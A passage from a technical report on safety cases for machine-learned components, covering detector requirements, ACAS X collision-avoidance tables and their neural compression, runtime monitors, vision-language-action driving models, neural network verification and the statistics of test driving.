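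A single accuracy figure also combines errors with different consequences. In the motorway study, Oboril and colleagues found that false alarms mattered much less than missed vehicles. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the car brake for one second can cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. This result applies to traffic on those motorways, and false alarms may matter more elsewhere. Separate limits for each type of error, like SMIRK's, let a team account for these differences.

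### A requirement refined in practice

Richard Hawkins, who also helped to develop AMLAS, takes the stop-sign requirements further in a worked example published by BSI, the British national standards body. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows the ISO/PAS 8800 framework and combines the three safety requirements into a single measure, mean average precision. This measure reflects how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes match the signs' true outlines. The detector must score at least 0.90 and maintain that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when a sign is partly hidden or damaged.

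Hawkins says the team must show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three safety requirements. The score alone does not guarantee this, because a detector that found 90 per cent of the signs, boxed them perfectly and reported no false ones would score about 0.90 but miss twice as many signs as SR1 allows. The use case explains how to check the threshold against the distance limit in SR3 but does not report a result.

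A numerical requirement can still be ambiguous. In the BSI version of SR2, when there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means, as in the AMLAS paper, that false signs should appear in fewer than 1 per cent of images, but read literally it could permit them in 99 per cent.

The requirements on the model lead to requirements on the data. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 types of sign, for a car that will drive in the UK. The team removed signs that do not appear on British roads and added synthetic images because it had too few with heavy rain. One requirement is that the data include images of every viable combination of the listed conditions. There are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. For 43 types of sign, that makes about 74,000 cases, more than the number of images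 collected. The team would need to justify leaving out many cases or fill the gaps artificially.

When the team tested the chosen model with artificial haze, it kept a score of 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5. To judge whether this is enough, someone has to relate the haze level to visibility in real fog and compare it with the car's operating conditions. If the model falls short, Hawkins suggests the team could add data, change the design or renegotiate the requirement so that the car has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team must tell the vehicle's developers when the component meets its requirements for only some of its inputs. If they accept a fog limit, the car will also need to detect when it has reached that limit and respond safely.

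### Disputes about the derivation

Like the innocuity argument for the runway system, these calculations depend on a complete list of hazards. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the vehicle's safety engineers have identified the right requirements. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, calls for a separate argument that the list of misperceptions includes every hazardous one the component could produce in a given situation. It suggests established techniques such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

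Paterson and colleagues report a medical example in which a team applied AMLAS to a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Using the tool in clinics revealed a hazardous condition that the team had not identified during design. The tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis. AMLAS allows for such corrections, but this one came only after doctors had begun to use the tool.

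The tolerable rate is also open to dispute, because no calculation can show how much harm people should accept. Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers have a severe accident every 10⁵ hours, and propose that automated cars do 10 to 100 times better. They also cite the German transport ministry, which requires "at least a diminution in harm" compared with human driving, a requirement that a small improvement would meet. In the illustrative example, the detector could miss one encounter in 100 if the limit equalled the estimated human rate, or the one in 10,000 calculated above if the limit were 100 times stricter. The human rate also covers severe accidents of every kind, so a team that used it for missed pedestrians alone would leave no allowance for other hazards.

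Engineers also disagree about how far they can define a requirement such as "detect pedestrians". Burton says the requirement needs to state which characteristics make someone a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the person may be, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate. Engineers can, in principle, set numbers for the last three. The first is harder, because a definition based on upright, walking figures could exclude a wheelchair user or a road worker climbing out of a manhole. Smith and colleagues cite the view that developers often choose machine learning because they cannot write a full specification, so demanding one may defeat the purpose of using it.

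One alternative is to require the car to brake for any object above a certain size. This avoids defining a pedestrian, but it would probably cause more ghost braking, such as for a large cardboard box. Another is to accept an incomplete definition and limit the errors within it, as in Burton's safety contract. The people who label the training and test images then decide who counts as a pedestrian. If they leave out wheelchair users, the detector can meet every numerical limit without having to detect a wheelchair user.

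## Where the design lies when behaviour is learned

A numerical limit sets what a learned component must achieve. A hazard claim also requires that the designers chose some feature to stop the hazard from leading to harm. In positive train control, a programmer wrote the braking calculation that does this. Nobody wrote the part of SMIRK's detector that recognises pedestrians, but its developers chose what the training would reward, which data to use, the network's structure, which trained model to keep and what to build around it. Any of these choices can count as design if someone made it because of the hazard and left a record of that reason.

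ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, is a useful example because its engineers stopped writing the rules by hand and published what they did instead. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts research computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners (Xa), large unmanned aircraft (Xu), small unmanned aircraft (sXu), and helicopters and air taxis (Xr).

### Costs in place of rules

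TCAS, the older system that ACAS Xa would replace, follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft's current paths in straight lines and alerts the pilots if they would soon pass too close to each other. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but the pilot descended on a controller's instruction, while the other crew followed TCAS and descended too. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later added a rule for this situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that making the logic robust in general requires a different kind of design.

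ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. The model has states (the positions and velocities of the aircraft), actions (the possible advisories), probabilities that one state will follow another after each action, and penalties. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a large penalty. An alert has a small penalty, because needless alerts disrupt traffic and make pilots trust the system less. Reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb adds to the penalty.

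A computer starts from the moment of a possible collision, where it knows the cost of every outcome, and works backwards one step at a time. For each state *s*, it finds the action *a* with the lowest expected cost:

*V(s) = the minimum over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]*

V(s) is the expected cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the cost of action a itself, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. Suppose, for illustration, that a near collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 5. The chance of a near collision is 2 per cent without an alert and 0.1 per cent with an order to climb. The expected cost is then 20 without an alert and 6 with the order, so the best action is to order a climb. If the designers raised the cost of an alert to 30, the expected cost of ordering a climb would be 31, and the best action would be to give no alert.

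The computer stores the results in a table, and software on the aircraft uses the table to look up the current state once a second. Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when an intruder is at almost the same altitude, the best action may be to delay the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will be higher. No engineer wrote that rule, but it follows from the costs and probabilities, so an engineer can explain it and change it.

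The model's assumptions are as much a part of the design as its costs. In a simplified version, Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The resulting table contained no alerts for the last five seconds before a collision, because the pilot could not respond in time. The real model allows for a wide range of response times, including short ones, so a late alert can still be worthwhile.

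MGHPCC describes the family as using machine learning, but a computer calculated the table from a model that engineers had written down, not from examples, so the table is not strictly a learned component. It still raises the same question about where the design lies, because nobody wrote its advisories individually, but the answer is fairly clear in this case.

### A record of intent

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team tuned the airliner version through nine rounds in fifteen months. The first round produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, the advisory changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and set an infinite penalty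 for any further reversal in the same encounter. The final round produced about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

This is strong evidence of intent because it connects an unwanted behaviour to a particular change and a measured result. It also reveals a compromise, since an infinite cost, taken literally, rules out a second reversal even where one would prevent a near collision. The team chose this because repeated reversals would confuse pilots and had not worked in the example. An assessor who reads the cost function can see the compromise and question it, which would be much harder if the same preference were hidden in a network's parameters.

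The team put safety ahead of reducing alerts. In simulations of millions of encounters, near collisions with ACAS X were 1.48 per cent of the number without any system, compared with 3.60 per cent for TCAS. The team separately counted near collisions that the system itself caused, which came to 0.81 per cent for ACAS X and 1.62 per cent for TCAS. This count is relevant to whether a feature adds an unacceptable new hazard.

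### Compressing the table

The table for horizontal manoeuvres by unmanned aircraft was too large for certified avionics. It originally needed hundreds of gigabytes, and still needed more than two gigabytes after engineers removed most of its entries. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to approximate the table in 2.4 megabytes. The network takes seven inputs, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

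Compressing the table into a network makes the connection between the design and the hazard less direct. The table's cost function refers to near collisions, but the network's training objective refers only to the table. The first objective was squared error, which measures how far the network's scores are from the table's. The best two advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can change which one ranks first. With this objective, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories.

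Julian and colleagues then changed the objective to add an extra penalty if the network scored the table's best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The network now kept 90 to 94 per cent of the turning advisories. The reason for the change is on record, so there is still evidence of intent, but it comes in two steps. One team chose costs to prevent collisions, and another chose an objective to preserve the resulting advisories, so a hazard claim for the network needs evidence for both steps.

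The new objective's extra penalties had the side effect of widening the gap between the scores of the best and next-best advisories. The real system adjusts the scores before it selects an advisory, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. Because of the wider gap, these adjustments changed the network's advisories less than they changed the table's. The team corrected this by applying the adjustments first and then training the network to prefer the advisory that came out best.

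Another change moved part of the safety function out of the network. The table adds a penalty for ending an alert while the two aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty starts and stops abruptly, and neural networks represent sudden jumps poorly, so the team removed it from the training data and added it to the network's output with a formula. An engineer can find and check the penalty in ordinary code.

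By then, the team had replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones because the large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. The team tested each version in 10 million simulated encounters.

| Version | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 14.7 | 2.70% |
| First set of small networks | 18.5 | 4.75% |
| Penalty moved into ordinary code | 15.6 | 4.35% |
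| Also trained on adjusted advisories | 14.5 | 3.14% |

The intention was the same throughout, but the first set of networks allowed 25 per cent more near collisions than the table. The final set allowed slightly fewer near collisions than the table, although the difference is only about 20 in 10 million encounters and could be due to chance. Julian and colleagues suggest that a network can outperform the table because it varies smoothly between the table's entries, whereas the table uses the nearest entry. If they are right, the improvement is a by-product of compression that nobody originally chose as a protection. A company that wanted to rely on it would have to analyse it first, as the railway regulator did with the speed limit at diamond crossings.

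The choice of a neural network may itself need a justification. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress each table from 944 megabytes to less than three with a branching diagram that stores each repeated pattern only once. The diagram gives the same advisory as the table for every entry but does not keep the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to avoid several aircraft at once, so this could be a good reason to prefer a network. A developer who relies on this reason should record it, since the diagram has no approximation errors to explain.

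### What each choice can show

The table below lists, for each kind of choice, a record that would connect it to the hazard.

| Choice | Record that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Training objective | An explanation of which errors lead to the hazard and how the objective penalises them |
| Data | A specification, written before the team collected the data, that lists the hazardous situations to include |
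| Structure | A comparison of possible structures on the hazardous situations, with the reason for the choice |
| Selection among models | Criteria fixed in advance, and the results of the rejected models |
| Parts around the network | A requirement that identifies the failure each part must catch |

Developers often choose data because they are available, so the runway alignment team's use of a public collection of simulated pictures is weak evidence of intent. The team's requirement to train on altered pictures is better evidence because the team wrote it to prevent a specific failure, even though they did not carry it out.

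The structure of a network usually reveals less. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks on simplified, publicly available versions of ACAS X. They compared networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 nodes per layer, mainly to find the combination that needed the least memory. Julian and colleagues divided their network into 45 to make it faster. Both choices helped the system fit on an aircraft, but neither was a protection against collisions. A structure could count as protection if, for example, a developer designed a pedestrian detector to take several successive images so that a moment of glare would not hide someone, and recorded that reason.

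Selecting among trained networks is easy to document, but the criterion matters. Christensen and colleagues trained each network five times and kept the run that reproduced the most of the table's advisories. This criterion treated a turn towards another aircraft as no worse than an unnecessary weak turn away from it. That was harmless in their system because a separate component corrects both errors. Without such a component, the criterion could favour a network that makes fewer but more dangerous mistakes. SMIRK's developers tied their choice of the detector's confidence cut-off more closely to a hazard, because they wanted to keep false detections, and so ghost braking, within a limit.

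### Does training to avoid a hazard amount to design?

A maker might say that its tool was trained to avoid a hazard and is therefore designed to address it. This argument needs three premises:

1. The training objective stands for the hazard.
2. Training achieved the objective.
3. The result holds in use.

The first attempt at compressing the ACAS Xu table is a counterexample to the first premise. Squared error was a reasonable objective for copying scores, and the network copied them well. But the aircraft acts on the advisory with the best score, and the network often got that advisory wrong when a turn was needed. The objective was close to what the engineers wanted, but it didn't measure whether the best advisory stayed the same. Developers may find such a gap only when they examine the resulting behaviour, as the ACAS X team did with the ten reversals.

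The second premise can fail even when the objective is suitable. Boniol and colleagues tested five networks from a widely used set of 45 that approximate the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where it gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it required a turn. The region where no manoeuvre is needed is large and uniform, so it is easier to learn than the narrow regions where the correct turn changes with small differences in position.

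These percentages are lower than those that Julian and colleagues report, but they come from small networks tested separately, not from a single large one. They also count every disagreement equally. A weak left turn in place of a strong one may still avoid the intruder, so a network that agrees with the table in 57 per cent of cases may still avoid collisions in the other 43 per cent. However, nobody can rely on the table's safety evidence for those cases without checking what the network does in them. Researchers have mathematically proved some properties of these networks, but not that they agree with the table.

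The parallel approaches that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe are a counterexample to the third premise. Aircraft landing side by side on closely spaced runways fly near each other on purpose. The early ACAS X model left out this normal part of flying because it is not very risky unless somebody makes a mistake. In tests on such approaches, the table issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS. The objective was sensible and the computer had optimised it properly, but the model was incomplete. The team found the problem before the system entered service and later developed a separate table for these approaches.

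Learned vision systems can also fail in use because they rely on misleading cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no dependable connection with it. Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in a set of training images are on striped crossings. A detector could reduce its training error by responding partly to the stripes. It would do well on test images from the same streets, then miss someone who crossed where there were no stripes. If the person and the stripes reduce the error equally, nothing in the training procedure favours the person.

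The runway network trained only on afternoon pictures did very badly at night, and it may have relied on such a cue. Whatever feature it used to find its position in daylight was missing or looked different after dark. The error figures do not identify that feature, so it could have been a misleading cue or a real runway marking that was too dark to see. To find out, the developers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by removing a shadow from a picture and leaving the rest unchanged.

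A training objective is evidence, sometimes good evidence, of what the designers intended, but it supports only the part of a hazard claim that concerns their choices. Showing that the chosen feature works requires evidence about the finished network. A maker with a training record but no such evidence can truthfully say only that it tried to address the hazard.

### Runtime monitors with a fallback

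Developers who cannot show that a network always behaves safely can add a runtime monitor, a separate part that checks the network's input, its output or the vehicle's state against a limit. When one of these crosses the limit, the monitor switches control from the network to a simpler fallback behaviour that engineers understand better. In a car, ordinary code could compare the radar distance to an obstacle with the car's stopping distance, and brake if the network had not braked in time.

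Much of the hazard claim then depends on the monitor. The maker has to show that the monitor detects the network's dangerous errors in time, that the fallback is safe in the situations where it takes over, and that the monitor does not intervene so often that it creates a new hazard. The maker no longer has to show that the network never makes a dangerous error. These points about the monitor and fallback are usually easier to show if engineers wrote the monitor's rules by hand, because they can trace each rule to the hazard.

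The Safety Nets that Christensen and colleagues built for their simplified versions of ACAS X are an unusually complete example. After training, the team ran each network on every entry of the original table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In operation, a check module looks up the current state among these corrections and returns the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise it uses the network. The networks alone reproduced on average 99.65 per cent of the entries in the horizontal system and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one.

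The combined system therefore gives the same advisory as the table for every entry. A worse network only needs more stored corrections, and so more memory. Christensen and colleagues conclude that even their poorest network could meet the verification objectives, and this is right for agreement with the table. Most of the design is then in the table and the check module, and the network saves space.

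The guarantee has limits. A real aircraft's state rarely matches a table entry exactly, so the software rounds it to the nearest entry. The horizontal system has 41 values for the direction of the intruder, or about one for every nine degrees, and the guarantee does not cover the directions in between. The simplified version also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 220 km/h). Because the Safety Net reproduces the table, it also reproduces any mistakes in it. If the table contained too many alerts for parallel approaches, a perfect Safety Net would issue all of them.

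Nobody could build such a list of corrections for a camera, because there are far too many possible images. The monitor has to recognise unfamiliar or implausible cases instead, and it may miss the ones that the network gets wrong. As with a detector's other protections in fog, the important measure is how often the monitor fails when the network is wrong. If the developers trained both on the same daylight images, a monitor that misses one error in 100 in tests might miss half of the network's own errors.

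Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend monitors to reduce the trust that a learned component needs, but warn developers not to assume that the monitor and the component fail independently. They advise developers to estimate from experiments, where possible, how often the two fail together. Using a different type of sensor for the monitor may help, though heavy rain can affect a camera and some other sensors at the same time.

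A monitor may also protect against only one of two hazards. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent ghost braking but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. If the check wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, it causes the more severe hazard, a missed pedestrian. The maker could reasonably cite the check in a hazard claim about ghost braking, but would have to count it as a possible cause of failure in a claim about missed pedestrians.

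### One network from image to steering

In the examples so far, the learned component does a limited job, such as finding a pedestrian or scoring five advisories. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has a broader job, turning camera images and instructions in ordinary words into driving actions, often with a written explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to argue that such models are safe and applies it to SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using a camera.

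The SMIRK team could set a limit on missed pedestrians because the detector reports each pedestrian it finds. A model that goes directly from image to steering need not produce such a report. If it misses someone, the only sign may be that the car does not slow down. A safety requirement therefore has to describe what the car does in a given situation. A failed test may not show whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected them and chose the wrong action.

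Instructions add another hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. The same instruction would be safe in an empty street, so developers cannot address the hazard just by giving the model a list of forbidden phrases. It is also harder to defend following instructions as a training objective, because obeying is useful but sometimes leads to harm.

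Yu and colleagues extend a conventional hazard analysis to cover instructions. They consider nine driving situations, including turning at a junction, overtaking and reversing, and ask what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also list "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is safe. They use this analysis to derive two safety case patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. The first is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the second that it accepts suitable ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but might ignore a passenger's request to stop.

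The patterns divide the claim by driving situation, not by component. This suits a model with no separate detector, but it leaves open where the design lies. In their analysis of an existing system, Yu and colleagues list "able to reject dangerous instructions" among SimLingo's functions, but this does not show that SimLingo's developers trained it for this purpose. An assessor would need the developers' records, such as training examples in which the right response was to refuse a dangerous instruction, and the results of tests on similar instructions. The same instruction can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another, so the people who label these examples make a design decision each time.

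The method's last steps are to search the system's documents for evidence and attach it to each of the most detailed claims. Yu and colleagues say the analysis should help engineers notice what is missing, but the published procedure has no step for a claim without evidence. Someone using it would have to be willing to leave that claim open. The patterns do not yet cover ambiguous or deliberately hostile instructions, conflicts between what the model sees and what it is told, or how the model handles uncertainty. Yu and colleagues leave these for later work. None of the nine situations mentions darkness or bad weather.

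SimLingo also produces written comments on its driving. A comment that the car is slowing for a pedestrian may be right, but it is another output of the same model and could be wrong about the driving. To use the comments as evidence of why the car acted, a developer would have to test their connection to the driving, for instance by removing the pedestrian from the scene and checking that both the comment and the speed change.

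A hand-written monitor can still support part of the claim. Ordinary code could block reversing whenever a rear sensor detects an object, regardless of the instruction or the model's output. An engineer could trace that rule to the hazard and test it separately. However, the rule would need a rear sensor, and the safety case for SimLingo lists no sensor other than the camera.

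## What proofs and tests can show about a learned component

A maker cannot check a trained network by reading its rules, so it needs other evidence that the finished component works. It can either prove mathematically that the network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some region, or run the network many times and count its failures. A proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, but engineers must be able to express both the region and the limits as formulas. Tests can include situations that nobody can express as a formula, but they cover only a small sample of those situations.

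### Proving a property of a network

Much of the research on such proofs uses the neural networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision avoidance tables. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described a solver that either proves a property of one of these networks or finds a counterexample. They tested it on a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Each network has five inputs and 300 internal units, and it scores the five advisories, with the lowest score being the best in this version.

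One of the ten properties, φ3, is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols:

*If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then y(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.*

Here ρ is the distance in feet between the two aircraft, θ is the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's nose, and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own. Both angles are in radians, and 3.10 radians is about 178 degrees, so the two are flying almost straight at each other. The speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, v and w, are in feet per second, and y is a score.

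The solver searches for an input that breaks the property. It treats the inputs as unknowns and writes the network as a set of equations, most of them linear. A standard algorithm called the simplex method can solve linear equations with limits on the unknowns, or show that they have no solution. The difficulty comes from the internal units, each of which calculates a weighted sum x of the previous layer's values and passes on max(0, x), an operation called a ReLU. Each unit is therefore in one of two states, passing on either x or zero.

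A network with one unit illustrates the method. Suppose the unit calculates h = max(0, x − 2), the output is y = 5 − h, and the property to prove is that y is at least 1 whenever x is between 0 and 5. If x is 2 or less, h is 0 and y is 5. If x is more than 2, y is 7 − x, which is at least 2. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x in the range.

A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Reluplex lets units break the ReLU rule and repairs them as it goes. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the solver could often work out the states of all the others.

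| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: for a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores 1,500 or less | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| φ2: for a similar intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| φ3: for an intruder ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| φ4: the same for a slower intruder ahead and moving away | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
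| φ5, φ6, φ9, φ10: the network gives the expected advisory in a particular region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| φ7: with large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| φ8: with large vertical separation after a weak left turn, it advises the same turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a property is refuted, the mistake may be in the property rather than the network. The networks that violate φ2 have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, in which case the property was wrong. A team that decides this after seeing the result needs to record its reasons, because the same argument could excuse a real fault. The counterexample to φ8 revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with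 the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

The proofs are also slightly less certain than proofs on paper, because the solver uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee rounding never makes a result wrong.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Property φ3 holds for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, but it gives little protection against a collision because it applies too late. At the lowest speeds it covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and aircraft at the same altitude need 500 feet between them to avoid a near collision. The networks must give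 good advice much earlier, and keep giving it as the encounter develops, to prevent a near collision.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They made assumptions that favour the system: its sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A system that is unsafe under these assumptions is very unlikely to be safe with real sensors and delays.

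Bak and Tran's method works backwards from the hazard, starting with every possible near collision and calculating where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps an earlier state only if the network would have given the advisory that leads from there to the near collision, then repeats the step. If a chain of states reaches back to where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range, the aircraft can start at a safe distance and still end in a near collision. To keep the number of states finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network.

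They could not prove the rounded system safe, so they used finer and finer rounding until they found near collisions that also happen without rounding. They did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed stays within stricter limits. The near collisions come from an early prototype and do not show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe. They also do not contradict the proof of φ3, which concerns a single advisory. The collision hazard can remain even though φ3 is true, so citing φ3 does not show that a maker has addressed the hazard.

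A proof of the whole encounter is much better evidence, but it covers only the modelled aircraft. If the proof assumes an immediate response, it doesn't cover a pilot or autopilot that takes five seconds to respond. The maker can add a delay to the model and run the proof again, but then has to show that real delays stay within the new limit.

### What the tools can handle now

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an annual contest between solvers. The organisers extended the ACAS Xu properties to 186 cases, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. Three solvers settled every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. At that speed, a developer who retrains the networks can rerun all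 186 cases within six hours.

The table shows how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, did on several kinds of network. A case counts as settled if the program proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Inputs | Property | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | The ten properties above | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft, with a picture generator | 4 | The output stays close to that of a simpler model | 60 of 60 |
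| Classifiers for small pictures of 100 kinds of object | 3,072 | The answer stays the same after slight changes to a picture | 129 of 200 |
| Simplified object detector | 8,112 | At least one box still finds the object after slight changes | 61 of 72 |
| VGG-16, a large picture classifier | 150,528 | The answer stays the same after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The program settled every case for the large classifier, despite its 138 million parameters. The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs as well as the size of the network, and some of these cases let only a single pixel change. Researchers are still extending the methods, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type developers commonly use for pictures.

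Most properties proved for components that take pictures as input are about robustness. The proof shows that no slight change to one particular picture alters the answer, for example when each brightness value may shift by up to 1/255 of its range. This rules out some strange failures, but a hazard claim about missed pedestrians needs much more. If the pedestrian wears a different coat or stands a few metres further left, thousands of pixels change too much for the proof to cover. Nobody can write a formula that describes all pictures containing a pedestrian, so engineers cannot give the solver the set of inputs that matters most.

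The taxiing benchmark avoids this problem by adding a second network that generates pictures. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The solver can then check every picture the generator produces within a range of positions and angles. This would suit a system like the runway alignment example, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet runway at dusk, for example, the proof does not cover one. Someone therefore has to show by other means that the generated pictures include what the real camera will see.

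Solvers can be wrong. One benchmark contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also describe counterexamples that break a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines round numbers differently. A maker should therefore check important proofs with a second solver and test the network on the computer the vehicle will carry. The organisers hope eventually to require solvers to output a proof that other software can check.

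### How many trials without a failure

A test result can support a failure rate even when nobody can write down the inputs. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each critical encounter, and encounters are independent. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit of p at 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough encounters that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

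*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

For small p, this is about 3/p. The illustrative limit of one missed encounter in 10,000, derived earlier from a tolerable collision rate, requires 29,956 encounters without a miss. If a car has one critical encounter every ten hours, that takes about 300,000 hours of driving. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would need just over a year.

One miss raises the required number of encounters to about 47,000, though it does not prove that the detector's miss rate exceeds the limit. The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A detector that misses one encounter in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 29,956 encounters.

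These numbers cover only one term of the calculation. The limit of 10⁻⁴ depends on the other protections failing after at most 1 in 100 of the detector's misses. To show this by the same formula, testers would need to observe 299 misses in which the other protections all worked. A detector at its limit produces 299 misses in about three million encounters, or 30 million hours of driving. Dividing the hazard into separate limits therefore saves no testing if the team has to observe every term on the road, but it can save a lot if the team can create misses deliberately, for instance by switching off the detector on a test track. The team then has to argue that the other protections work as well in real misses, which may occur mainly in fog or darkness, as in the staged ones.

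### The classic limits on testing

Testing a single system against the strictest European railway target, one failure per billion hours, would require about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that such long test times make it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. They also rejected a common alternative, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system compares the results. Calculating the reliability of such a system requires assuming that the versions fail independently, and testing that assumption for very rare failures takes just as long. The same objection applies to the three similar networks in the runway alignment system.

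In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument. If engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is about one half. So if a team's only evidence is 300,000 hours without a miss, the chance of a miss in the next 300,000 hours is also about one half. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day would drive that many hours in about four days.

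Kalra and Paddock applied the trial-count argument to automated cars in 2016. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) cite this work in *CUBICS* for the view that test driving is not a practical way to show that catastrophic events are rare enough. A large fleet can eventually cover the distance, but the public is exposed to the risk while it is being measured.

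Teams can still test against moderate limits. Staging 30,000 encounters on a test track at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. The classic argument is strongest against claims about extremely rare failures.

### Counting what the engineers already know

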